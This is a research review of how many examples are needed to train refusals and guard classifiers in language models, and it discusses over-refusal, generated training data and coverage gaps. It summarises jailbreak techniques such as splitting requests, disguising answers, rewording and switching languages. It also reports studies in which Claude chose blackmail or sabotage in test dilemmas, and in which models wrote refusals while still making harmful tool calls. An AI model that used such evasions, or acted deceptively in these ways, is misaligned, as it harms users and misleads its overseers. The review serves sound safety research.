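The trained assistant was safer with 50 random examples than the base model was with 100 selected ones. In the earlier table, Llama 2 needed between 150 and 250 random examples to get down to a score of 1.28. Its scores at 50 and 100 examples were also close to those of the Llama 3 base model, which suggests that Llama 2 was also learning to refuse more or less from scratch, although the paper's title refers to "forgetting".

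We can't tell from this comparison how much each safety example helped, because there are no scores for either version of Llama 3 without safety examples. Some of the assistant's advantage may have remained after fine-tuning on the general instructions alone. Going from 50 to 100 random examples improved the assistant's score by 0.45 and the base model's by 0.29, but with selected examples the two improved equally.

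Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, taught the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow general instructions, then trained it on 1,200 random safety examples. Depending on the test, it still answered 1.7% to 8.0% of plain harmful requests unsafely, and 20% to 24% of disguised ones. The model that Zhang, He and colleagues repaired to 0% with one example was the Instruct version of the same Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference between 1,200 examples and one is too large to be due to the tests alone.

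A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two models with the same pretraining on the same single refusal, one that had learned to refuse and then lost the ability, and one that had never learned. None of these studies did that. The experiment would also need a base model whose pretraining data contained few chatbot conversations, since a model pretrained on thousands of refusals from the web would not be learning to refuse from scratch.

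If the pharmacy chain's chatbot used to decline requests for prescription drugs and stopped after an update, one refusal example may well bring the behaviour back. But the original developers probably never taught it to avoid recommending a certain painkiller to customers who take blood thinners. If the chain wants to add that rule, there may be no earlier behaviour to recover, in which case the hundreds of examples in the base-model experiments are a better guide to the number needed.

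### Adding harmless examples

Li and colleagues also kept the number of examples fixed and changed what they were. They trained the Llama 3.1 base model on 2,400 examples in each case, using safety examples, harmless requests that sound harmful, or half of each. The rates are averages over six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless ones:

| 2,400 training examples | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
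|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with harmless ones halved over-refusal but raised the rate of unsafe answers by 2.3 percentage points. That is probably a good tradeoff for a chatbot that gets far more harmless requests than harmful ones, though not if the harmful ones are about something as dangerous as nerve agents.

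The number of safety examples made much less difference in this range. A model fine-tuned on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of harmful requests and refused 52% of harmless ones. With all 19,000 examples, the figures were 2.0% and 49%. But on a second base model, Qwen3.5-9B, the larger set increased over-refusal from 35% to 40%. Bianchi and colleagues' finding that over-refusal grows with the number of examples therefore seems to hold up to a couple of thousand examples, by which point most of the increase has occurred.

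Li and colleagues selected their safety examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as biological weapons. An algorithm repeatedly picked the request that added the most new safety features per word. On one test of disguised requests, a model trained on 1,200 examples chosen this way gave unsafe answers 10.0% of the time, compared with 19.7% when the examples were chosen at random. Without dividing by the number of words, the algorithm tended to pick long requests, and the model did worse on short, plain ones.

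Language models wrote most of this material. In the only human work that the paper describes, one professional annotator checked 200 harmless requests and judged 91% of them suitable, meaning that they were harmless but likely to trigger a refusal.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a training example has to supply the thinking as well as the refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four such models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones. In one version, every harmful request had the same one-sentence refusal and no thinking. In another, GPT-4o wrote a short piece of reasoning before each refusal. The last three columns average the attack success rates for plain requests and two kinds of attack:

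| Model | Plain harmful requests answered at the start | Attack success at the start | After 1,000 bare refusals | After 1,000 refusals with short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% | 60.0% | 34.7% | 6.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% | 52.0% | 26.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 60.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% |

For the first model, a thousand bare refusals brought no improvement on average. The better a model already was at refusing plain requests, the more the bare refusals helped it resist attacks. This would make sense if bare refusals mainly strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, while a model without that tendency needs examples that explain why a request is harmful. Four models that also differ in size and origin are not enough to establish this, and each rate is based on only 50 harmful questions.

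Training on the bare refusals also lowered Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test from 63.9% to 25.9%, and the 32-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test from 92.2% to 52.2%. The models had probably learned to skip their reasoning on other problems too. Training on refusals with short reasoning lowered scores much less.

The 1,000 examples contain at most 200 different harmful questions, because the researchers combined 200 questions with 20 templates for disguising them, then sampled from the results. They also compared 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples on the smallest model. Attacks succeeded much less often with 1,000 examples than with 100, while over-refusal rose slightly and reasoning ability did not decline.

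The content of the reasoning could matter more than the number of examples. In many of the examples it wrote, DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, rejected the harmful request but wavered over whether to play along with the disguise, for instance by adopting a character the user had asked for. These examples passed an automatic safety filter because they contained nothing harmful. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time after training on 250 examples free of wavering and other risky reasoning, compared with 45% after training on 250 examples screened only by the filter.

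*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that careful selection similarly reduces the number of examples needed. Training on 700 examples made reasoning models about as safe as training on all 40,000 in the collection they came from. When a language model selected the examples, a similar result took 5,616. Training on the 700 takes little compute, but someone still had to produce the 40,000.

The 100 harmless examples in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' training set were essential for limiting over-refusal. Leaving them out lowered attack success on the smallest model from 4.0%–7.3% to 1.3%–2.0%, but raised over-refusal from at most 12% to as much as 54.7%. In *R1-ACT* (2025), adding just 100 harmless examples also drastically reduced over-refusal in a reasoning model. The first study may overstate the improvement, because its harmless training examples and harmless test questions both came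 from XSTest, whose questions follow a few recognisable patterns.

Most of these experiments measure only what a model writes, but many models can now act by calling tools such as a web browser. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples. Only three of the models made fewer harmful tool calls while still using the tool normally for harmless requests.

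## Expanding a few labels with generated examples and written policies

A language model can turn a few human judgements into a large training set. For instance, it could write 100 variants of each of the 60 unacceptable messages that the pharmacist found, changing the drug, the excuse or the wording. Each variant would get the same label as the original, so a guard model could then train on 6,000 unacceptable requests. Checking one variant in 20 would require 300 more hand labels.

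The pharmacist could instead write a rule, such as "do not help anyone get prescription medicine without a prescription", and have a model write some requests that break it and some that don't. The label then comes first, and the model writes a request to fit it.

Both shortcuts can leave gaps in the guard model's training data. If none of the 60 messages came from someone who wanted to take a pet's medicine, the variants may not include that request either. The written rule covers it, but the training data will include such a case only if the generating model happens to produce one.

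### One observed attack per strategy

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an early controlled test of the first method. They studied jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that a model answers it. The test covered six known strategies, including encoding the request and approaching the subject gradually over a conversation. It had four steps:

1. The researchers gave the defence one successful attack from each strategy.
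2. A language model summarised how the attack worked, then tried to write similar attacks with other harmful goals. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The researchers fine-tuned an existing guard model on these attacks and on harmless requests. They set its threshold so that it would block about as many harmless requests as before.
4. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies that it had not seen.

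Averaged over three protected models, about 4 of every 1,000 attacks that had worked before still worked if the strategy was unchanged, and about 64 if it was altered. The altered versions were still related to the six strategies, so the test doesn't show how well the guard would work against a completely new one.

When Peng and colleagues trained the guard with the generated attacks, the average attack success rate was about 1.3%. It was 12% when they trained the guard only on the original attacks, repeated to make a training set of the same size. Since the amount of training was the same, the improvement must have come from the variety of the examples. Increasing the generating model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters cut attack success by about 40%, though not steadily.

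Six observed attacks is very few, but the guard model had already learned to recognise harmful requests. A model also judged which attacks had succeeded, so the test involved almost no human labelling. The effect on harmless requests is less certain. The harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of real conversations, whose compilers had removed inappropriate content, so few of them would have resembled harmful requests closely enough to test for over-refusal.

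Someone also has to notice the first attack before anyone can generate variants of it. Peng and colleagues therefore think the method may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

Companies have since built similar updates into their safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a policy of regularly updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming (having people try to break a system), according to a copy of the policy on ConductAtlas. To notice attacks sooner, Zhang, Xia and colleagues had Claude briefly assess the safety of each conversation after replying (*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). This revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped the company improve its other classifiers. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially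 harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two models, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

### Adding explanations to existing labels

A generated explanation can also make each human label more informative. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) took a large collection of conversations that people and models had labelled as harmful or harmless. They had DeepSeek-R1 explain why each label was right, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation before giving its verdict.

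The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The rules in the custom policies can differ from those in the training data.

| Training data | Passes over the data | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| All labels, no explanations | 5 | 0.832 | 0.845 |
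| All labels with explanations | 5 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| 5,000 labels with explanations | 5 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| 500 labels with explanations | 50 | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 500 labels with explanations | 5 | 0.746 | – |

When the labels came with explanations, a guard trained on 5,000 of them did as well on the standard tests as one trained on the full collection. With only 500 labels, the guard was worse after five passes than the model with no extra training, but after 50 passes it scored 0.828, close to the 0.842 from five passes over 5,000 labels. Those last two runs used the same amount of training, so much of the apparent benefit of more labels probably came from training for longer.

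The number of labels the explanations saved is harder to estimate, because the main results do not include a guard trained on 5,000 or 500 labels without explanations. Such a guard might also have done nearly as well as one trained on the full collection. The clearest benefit is on custom policies, where explanations raised the score from 0.845 to 0.878 with the same labels. This makes sense because an explanation connects a verdict to a particular rule, and a guard that has learned to make such connections can also make them for new rules.

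One-sentence explanations worked as well as long ones on the standard tests, but not on custom policies (0.854). An explanation cannot correct a bad label, and DeepSeek-R1 would probably have justified one, because it already had the label when it wrote the explanation. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 explanations to find common faults, but acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the explanations were correct.

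The researchers also tried training more on difficult examples. A trained guard classified every training example four times and got 85% of them right every time. The researchers treated those it got right two or three times as difficult, and added extra copies of them for a second round of training. This improved the score by only about 0.5%. The technique also needs a label for every example to identify the guard's mistakes, so it just gets slightly more out of existing labels.

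### Writing examples from a policy

Developers who start from a policy may not need hand-labelled examples. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training custom guard models, needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. It divides the subject into several dimensions so that the generated cases vary, and has models debate whether each label is right. Both steps were essential for good training data, which suggests that just asking a model for examples is not enough. On four tasks, guard models with 3 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat much larger models.

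Some developers use written policies for AI agents, whose long sequences of actions are expensive to label by hand. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) deals with agents that skip a required step. A language model wrote 10,000 templates, each listing a task and any duties the agent would neglect, and then generated actions to match. *RePolicy* (2026) pairs each generated sequence with a written policy, because the label "unsafe" does not show which requirement applies.

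The company Astroware divided 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories to train the guard model *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The collection has about 1.26 million prompts, roughly 430 per subcategory on average. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. Across seven tests, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to mistakes in the tests' own labels. They were judging their own model, but anyone can download it and check the results.

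#### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled drugs. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Anthropic has not published the number of human labels behind the classifiers.

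In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in that version. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. One classifier read only the request and another read only the answer, so more training examples might not have helped with the disguised answers. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, trained on the same kind of generated data as before.

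Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 attempts against the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses found, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally vulnerable.

Cunningham and colleagues then made the system cheaper to run and harder to break. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with the 0.38% reported for the first version. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but such an attack may still exist. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none against an intermediate version, but experts outside the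 programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The flag rate can also be low across all traffic but high in one field. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because of false positives. These blocks may not have come from the same kind of classifier, but they show why the average rate for all users is a poor estimate of how often a biologist gets blocked.

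### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic also trains Claude itself on generated examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmail or sabotage. It did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then had Claude generate similar dilemmas and used a model to remove every response that took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining responses reduced the rate only to 15%.

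Next, they gave Claude extra instructions for writing the responses, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. The responses now tended to include ethical reasoning as well as the right action, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 responses, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

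In an even more efficient dataset, users rather than the AI face the ethical dilemmas, and Claude advises them. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, reducing the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score without a similar improvement elsewhere.

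Claude produced the advice from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. It wrote a scenario based on one section, revised the user's question, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer using that section. The rate of misbehaviour was 2% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision of the question, and 19% when they left out the final rewrite. Rewriting the answers against a written standard therefore mattered far more than revising the questions.

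The report gives the number of tokens and transcripts but not the number of human labels, so it shows a saving only in generated text. People also wrote the constitution and the instructions, and that work has no obvious equivalent in labels.

### Generating labels for real cases

Google used a model to label real cases instead of writing new ones. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to block advertisements that are offensive only next to a particular search. For example, an advertisement for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless in itself but offensive next to a search for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

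Such pairs are rare. The finished filter blocks about one offer in 10,000. If offensive pairs were as common as blocked offers, people would have to label about 10 million random pairs to find 1,000 of them. The researchers therefore started from advertisements that people had already labelled offensive. They linked these to other advertisements with similar pictures or web pages, and used the links to find borderline pairs.

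People labelled several thousand of these pairs, which the researchers used to help train a large "teacher" model based on Google's Gemini. The teacher then labelled millions more for a smaller "student" model, which is fast enough to check advertisements as they are served. People also labelled the initial advertisements and the test set, sometimes with several raters judging the same pair, and experts reviewed likely mistakes. Google has not published the total amount of human labelling.

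In a live experiment, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous filter, with no increase in false positives. The previous filter had learned only from human labels, but it was also a simpler model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the machine-made labels alone.

### Inherited blind spots

The main objection to generated data is that it can repeat the gaps in the original examples and the faults of the model that produces it. The weaker results on altered attacks in *Rapid Response* support the first concern. On the second, *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) says that if developers simply ask a model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflect that model's training and not the policy they want to teach. Simple prompting also often produces harmless requests, and training on these leads to over-refusal.

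Generated prompts also tend to be tidier and more uniform than messages from real people, so a guard may do better on generated tests than in use. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to prevent this by imitating the style of real messages. Google's method avoids the problem by using real advertisements and searches, although the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

But generated data can be less flawed than the model that generated it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that reduced its own rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. When it had a written standard to revise its answers against, it could evidently write better ones than it usually gave. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected responses with the model that Anthropic used to score answers during training than when they used a simple check for unethical actions. They believe that the scoring model, like Claude,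 was poor at judging what was appropriate in these dilemmas.

Blind spots are hardest to detect when the model that checks the results shares them. Another Gemini model counted the offensive advertisements in Google's live experiment. Suppose the old filter let through 100 offensive pairs, including 20 of a kind that no Gemini model recognises, and the new filter blocked 65 of the other 80. The checking model would count an 81% fall, from 80 to 15, when the real fall was 65%, from 100 to 35.

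Kumar and colleagues gave the checking model a different design from the teacher's to reduce this risk. They also compared its judgements with those of human experts on difficult cases. When the model and an expert disagreed, a panel sided with the model more often, but the researchers do not say how often. The panel reviewed only disagreements, so it would not have caught an offensive advertisement that both the expert and the model had passed. Better evidence comes from a separate test set labelled by people, on which the student scored more than twice as high as the previous filter.

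Companies can run tests that outsiders can't, such as measuring how often a filter blocks real users. Their reports are most convincing where they disclose failures, as Anthropic did with the jailbreaks that outside experts found. But without the companies' data and models, other researchers can't repeat most of these experiments. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues compared systems built with different numbers of human labels. Google built a working filter with the help of several thousand labels on carefully chosen cases, added to an unknown number of others, but its result doesn't show whether a few hundred would have done as well.

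## Tests of what small refusal sets leave uncovered

Researchers look for coverage gaps by training a model to refuse one kind of request and then testing it on others. They may change the topic, wording, language or task, or use harmless requests that look harmful. A model may answer harmful requests that are very different from its refusal examples, or refuse harmless ones that closely resemble them. For example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot might refuse to supply prescription drugs when asked in English but agree when asked in Slovenian. It might also refuse to explain the label on a customer's own medicine.

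### Training on a single topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusals about politics alone, to make it refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual political questions. They tested it on politics, three general collections of harmful requests, and XSTest's 250 harmless questions, which resemble harmful ones.

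| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Other harmful requests answered unsafely | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

This training set was large, with 40,401 refusals that Qwen3-8B wrote itself under instructions to refuse. The model had trained on them four times before this test. A guard model checked the refusals, so their number doesn't show how much work people did.

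The fall from 26.3% to 0.1% could reflect transfer from politics to other kinds of harm, or a general tendency to refuse. A model that refused everything would score 0%, and this one refused three-quarters of the XSTest questions. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also cite ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains the same model on many kinds of harmful request. In ThinkSafe's published results, the model gave an average of 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three collections and refused only 1.2% of XSTest questions. The test conditions may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a model can become much safer without refusing so many harmless questions.

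The way developers generate refusals can also create a coverage gap. Given one attempt at each of 40,293 requests, Qwen3-8B failed to produce a usable refusal for 8,009, or about 20%. Developers often discard such failures, which may remove the requests that the model most needs training to refuse. Retrying with stronger instructions left only 79 requests without a refusal, although López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that the more complete set produced a better model.

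### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three base models on 1,000 refusal examples and 20,000 general instructions, following Bianchi and colleagues' recipe. Two of the three refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but over-refusal rose above 20%. During training, refusals of harmful requests rose together with refusals of harmless requests that resemble them.

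Their explanation is that training on one request also changes the answers to similar ones. If a training step makes the model more likely to refuse request x, the change for another request x′ is roughly

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how far the two requests depend on the same weights in the model. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes, and that it hardly changed during training. Ordinary refusal training therefore did little to help the models distinguish the two.

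A much simpler model shows why this causes both kinds of error. Suppose it scores requests on two features, violent words and harmful intent. Each refusal example adds one point to every feature it contains, and each answered example subtracts one. The table gives the scores after training on one refusal of a violently worded threat, and again after adding an answer to the computer question.

| Request | Score after the refusal | Score after the refusal and the answer |
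|---|---|---|
| Harming a person, in violent words | 2 | 1 |
| How to kill a computer process | 1 | 0 |
| Harming a person, in mild words | 1 | 1 |
| A soup recipe | 0 | 0 |

After training on the refusal example alone, the model gives the computer question and the mildly worded threat the same score, so it must refuse both or answer both. Adding the harmless example cancels the point for violent words and leaves the point for harmful intent. It also lowers the score of the violent threat, which is a drawback. A real language model has no ready-made feature for intent, which makes it harder to separate intent from violent wording.

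Before teaching any refusals, Lu and colleagues add a training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes. They report that this reduces over-refusal and preserves safety. But the 250 lookalikes are the XSTest questions, which are also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the results on the other four are better evidence.

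### Matched pairs that differ in intent

López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in what the user wants. In the harmless request of one pair, the user asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy. In the harmful request, the user asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously. Many people would consider the second request legitimate too, and the researchers say that whoever deploys the model can choose the boundary.

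The model was tested on 1,539 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, all kept out of training. Adding 4,986 harmless requests from other pairs to the training data cut refusals of harmless test requests from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

The improvement did not extend far. In another comparison, adding harmless requests from pairs reduced refusals of such requests from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the model still refused 13.2% of XSTest questions. This makes sense, because training on questions about refugee policy would not teach a model how to interpret "kill a process".

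To reduce that kind of mistake, the researchers generated nearly 12,000 harmless requests of 18 types, such as figures of speech and questions about historical violence. Adding these to the refusal examples reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The source of the answers also seemed to matter. With general harmless requests, replacing another model's answers with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe answers increased modestly.

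### Training on reasons without the refusal phrase

A typical refusal example begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the two parts separately. They trained four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples from the collection by Bianchi and colleagues, using a language model to rewrite the responses. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two tests of harmful requests:

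| Response used in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal phrase | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Just 256 safety examples caused severe over-refusal when their responses began with a stock phrase. This may be partly because the examples made up 20% of the training data, more than twice the largest share that Bianchi and colleagues used.

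If every response to a harmful request in the training data opens with the same words, the model can learn to produce them in response to anything those requests have in common, including a single word such as "shoot". Responses that open with a reason for refusing vary more. An explanation that counterfeiting is illegal suits a request about counterfeiting but not one about burglary, so the model has to use more of the request to predict it.

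Kim and Kim tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons instead of a refusal. The model then answered 44% of the XSTest questions, compared with 39% with a refusal phrase and 71% with reasons alone. The fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the problem, even when its words have nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised the rate from 39% to only 55%.

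In another experiment, they added the refusal phrase only when the harmful request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share for questions with "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. The results for "money" are less convincing, because the share of those questions answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word was paired with the refusal phrase. Each word also had only 50 test questions.

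Leaving out the refusal phrase may slightly weaken safety. On MaliciousInstruct, unsafe compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. But across four collections that include disguised harmful requests, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both the phrase and reasons.

OpenAI has tried training models based on whether the answer is safe, rather than whether the request is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it safely can. Compared with refusal training, this maintained or improved safety in every category of harm and made the answers more helpful.

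### Measuring distance from the examples

Most transfer tests compare a few groups of requests, such as politics and weapons. In *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) proposes measuring how refusal changes with distance from the training prompts. The design uses 47 training prompts, taken from a collection of more than 80,000, and 2,999 test prompts at various distances from them. The distances come from the model's embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text. Wang presented the design at a seminar in May 2026, and there does not seem to be a paper with the results yet.

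Such an experiment could show how quickly the effect of a refusal example fades with distance. But all three of Wang's models had already learned to refuse, so refusals far from the example might come from their earlier training. Researchers would have to subtract the rate at which each model refused before fine-tuning.

A request's closeness to a training example also doesn't show whether a model should refuse it. "How do I kill a process?" may be closer to a violent training example than a mildly worded threat is. A complete test therefore needs harmless requests at each distance as well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes this approach to over-refusal. It uses a language model to rewrite the parts of a request that trigger refusal, with three levels of closeness to the original. The closest version keeps every person or thing, event and action, the next may drop one of them,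 and the most distant may drop any number.

### Changes in wording

Even models with extensive safety training can fail when a harmful request is reworded. *Mood Matters* (2026) gave 16 models the same harmful requests in different sentence forms. Compared with direct commands, the most effective form raised attack success over ten attempts by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. In three of the eight model families, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one. A company can't assume that a larger model or a longer list of refusals will cover sentence forms missing from the examples.

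*PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the success of harmful past-tense requests to refusal data that is mostly in the present tense. Its benchmark pairs present-tense and past-tense requests so that developers can add the missing past-tense examples. But many past-tense questions really are about history, so adding only refusals may close this gap while also making the model refuse historians.

### Other languages

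Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the internal signal for refusing. They trained the models on 2,889 English requests, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They then tested 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 languages. These are some of the attack success rates for the 70-billion-weight model:

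| Test language | Before training | After English examples only | After examples in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| French | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

Training on English refusals carried over well to French and Polish but left large gaps in Slovak and Slovenian. Training on refusals in all 12 languages worked better. That set was 12 times as large, but its size doesn't fully explain the improvement, because training on 17,334 examples in six widely used languages still left attack success in Slovenian at 11.1%.

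The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, gave a different result. Training on English alone cut its average attack success to 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for training on all 12 languages. But English-only training also made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40%. The model may have learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request, which is safe but of little use to people who can't read English.

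Transfer also depends on the language of the examples. After training on English, the smaller model answered 6% of harmful Latvian requests, but after training on Latvian it answered 35% of harmful English ones. Training on Polish worked better for Czech, a related language (5.6% attack success), than for Latvian (19.6%).

These experiments restored lost refusals and used only European languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, finds that safety behaviour often weakens in languages with little training data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares, across languages, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, less than 1% of the English signal carried over to direct Hausa translations. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026),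 transfer depends on how well the model's safety training worked in the source language. This may help explain why Latvian examples did so little for English.

### Tools and other tasks

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has the tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only talk, and in another it had tools for actions such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data.

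Across five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation led to a forbidden action when tools were available. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost the same share in conversation, 75% and 76%, but their failure rates with tools were 52% and 23%. The requests with tools also named the tool to use, so some of the difference between conversation and tool use may come from the wording. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these effects more clearly, and finds that refusals become less common when tools are available and even less common when the instructions tell the model to act.

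Training on written refusals only partly prevents harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested it on seven models, and it helped three. In those three, harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, but the models still called the tool for about 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Two of the other four stopped using the tool for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Before this training, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same reply, so a developer who read only the text would have thought the model had declined.

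Refusals may carry over better between topics than between tasks. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that can answer questions about a picture or mark where something is in it. After training on refusals about direct harm, the model also refused 73% of harmful marking requests that involved bias. But when the training data had refusals only for questions, the model refused hardly any more harmful marking requests than before. Training on refusals for the marking task carried over to questions, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

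### Why average scores hide the gaps

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its chatbot on 950 harmless messages and 50 harmful ones. Fifty of the harmless messages look harmful, and the chatbot refuses 37 of them. Ten of the harmful messages are in a language missing from the refusal examples, and the chatbot answers eight of them. It handles everything else correctly.

The model's overall accuracy is 95.5%, with an over-refusal rate of 3.9% and an attack success rate of 16%. But it refuses 74% of the harmless messages that look harmful and answers 80% of the harmful messages in the missing language. The company would find both problems only by scoring those groups separately.

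*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports results from one kind of training that lacked a balance of harmful and harmless requests. After this training, refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose only from 3.0% to 5.2%, a difference that could be chance, but refusals on XSTest rose from 6.5% to 23.5%.

Averages over different wordings have the same problem. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that two older GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time, but at least one small rewording succeeded for about a third of the requests they initially refused. Both can be true because small chances of success add up over several rewordings, as they do over repeated attempts at one request.

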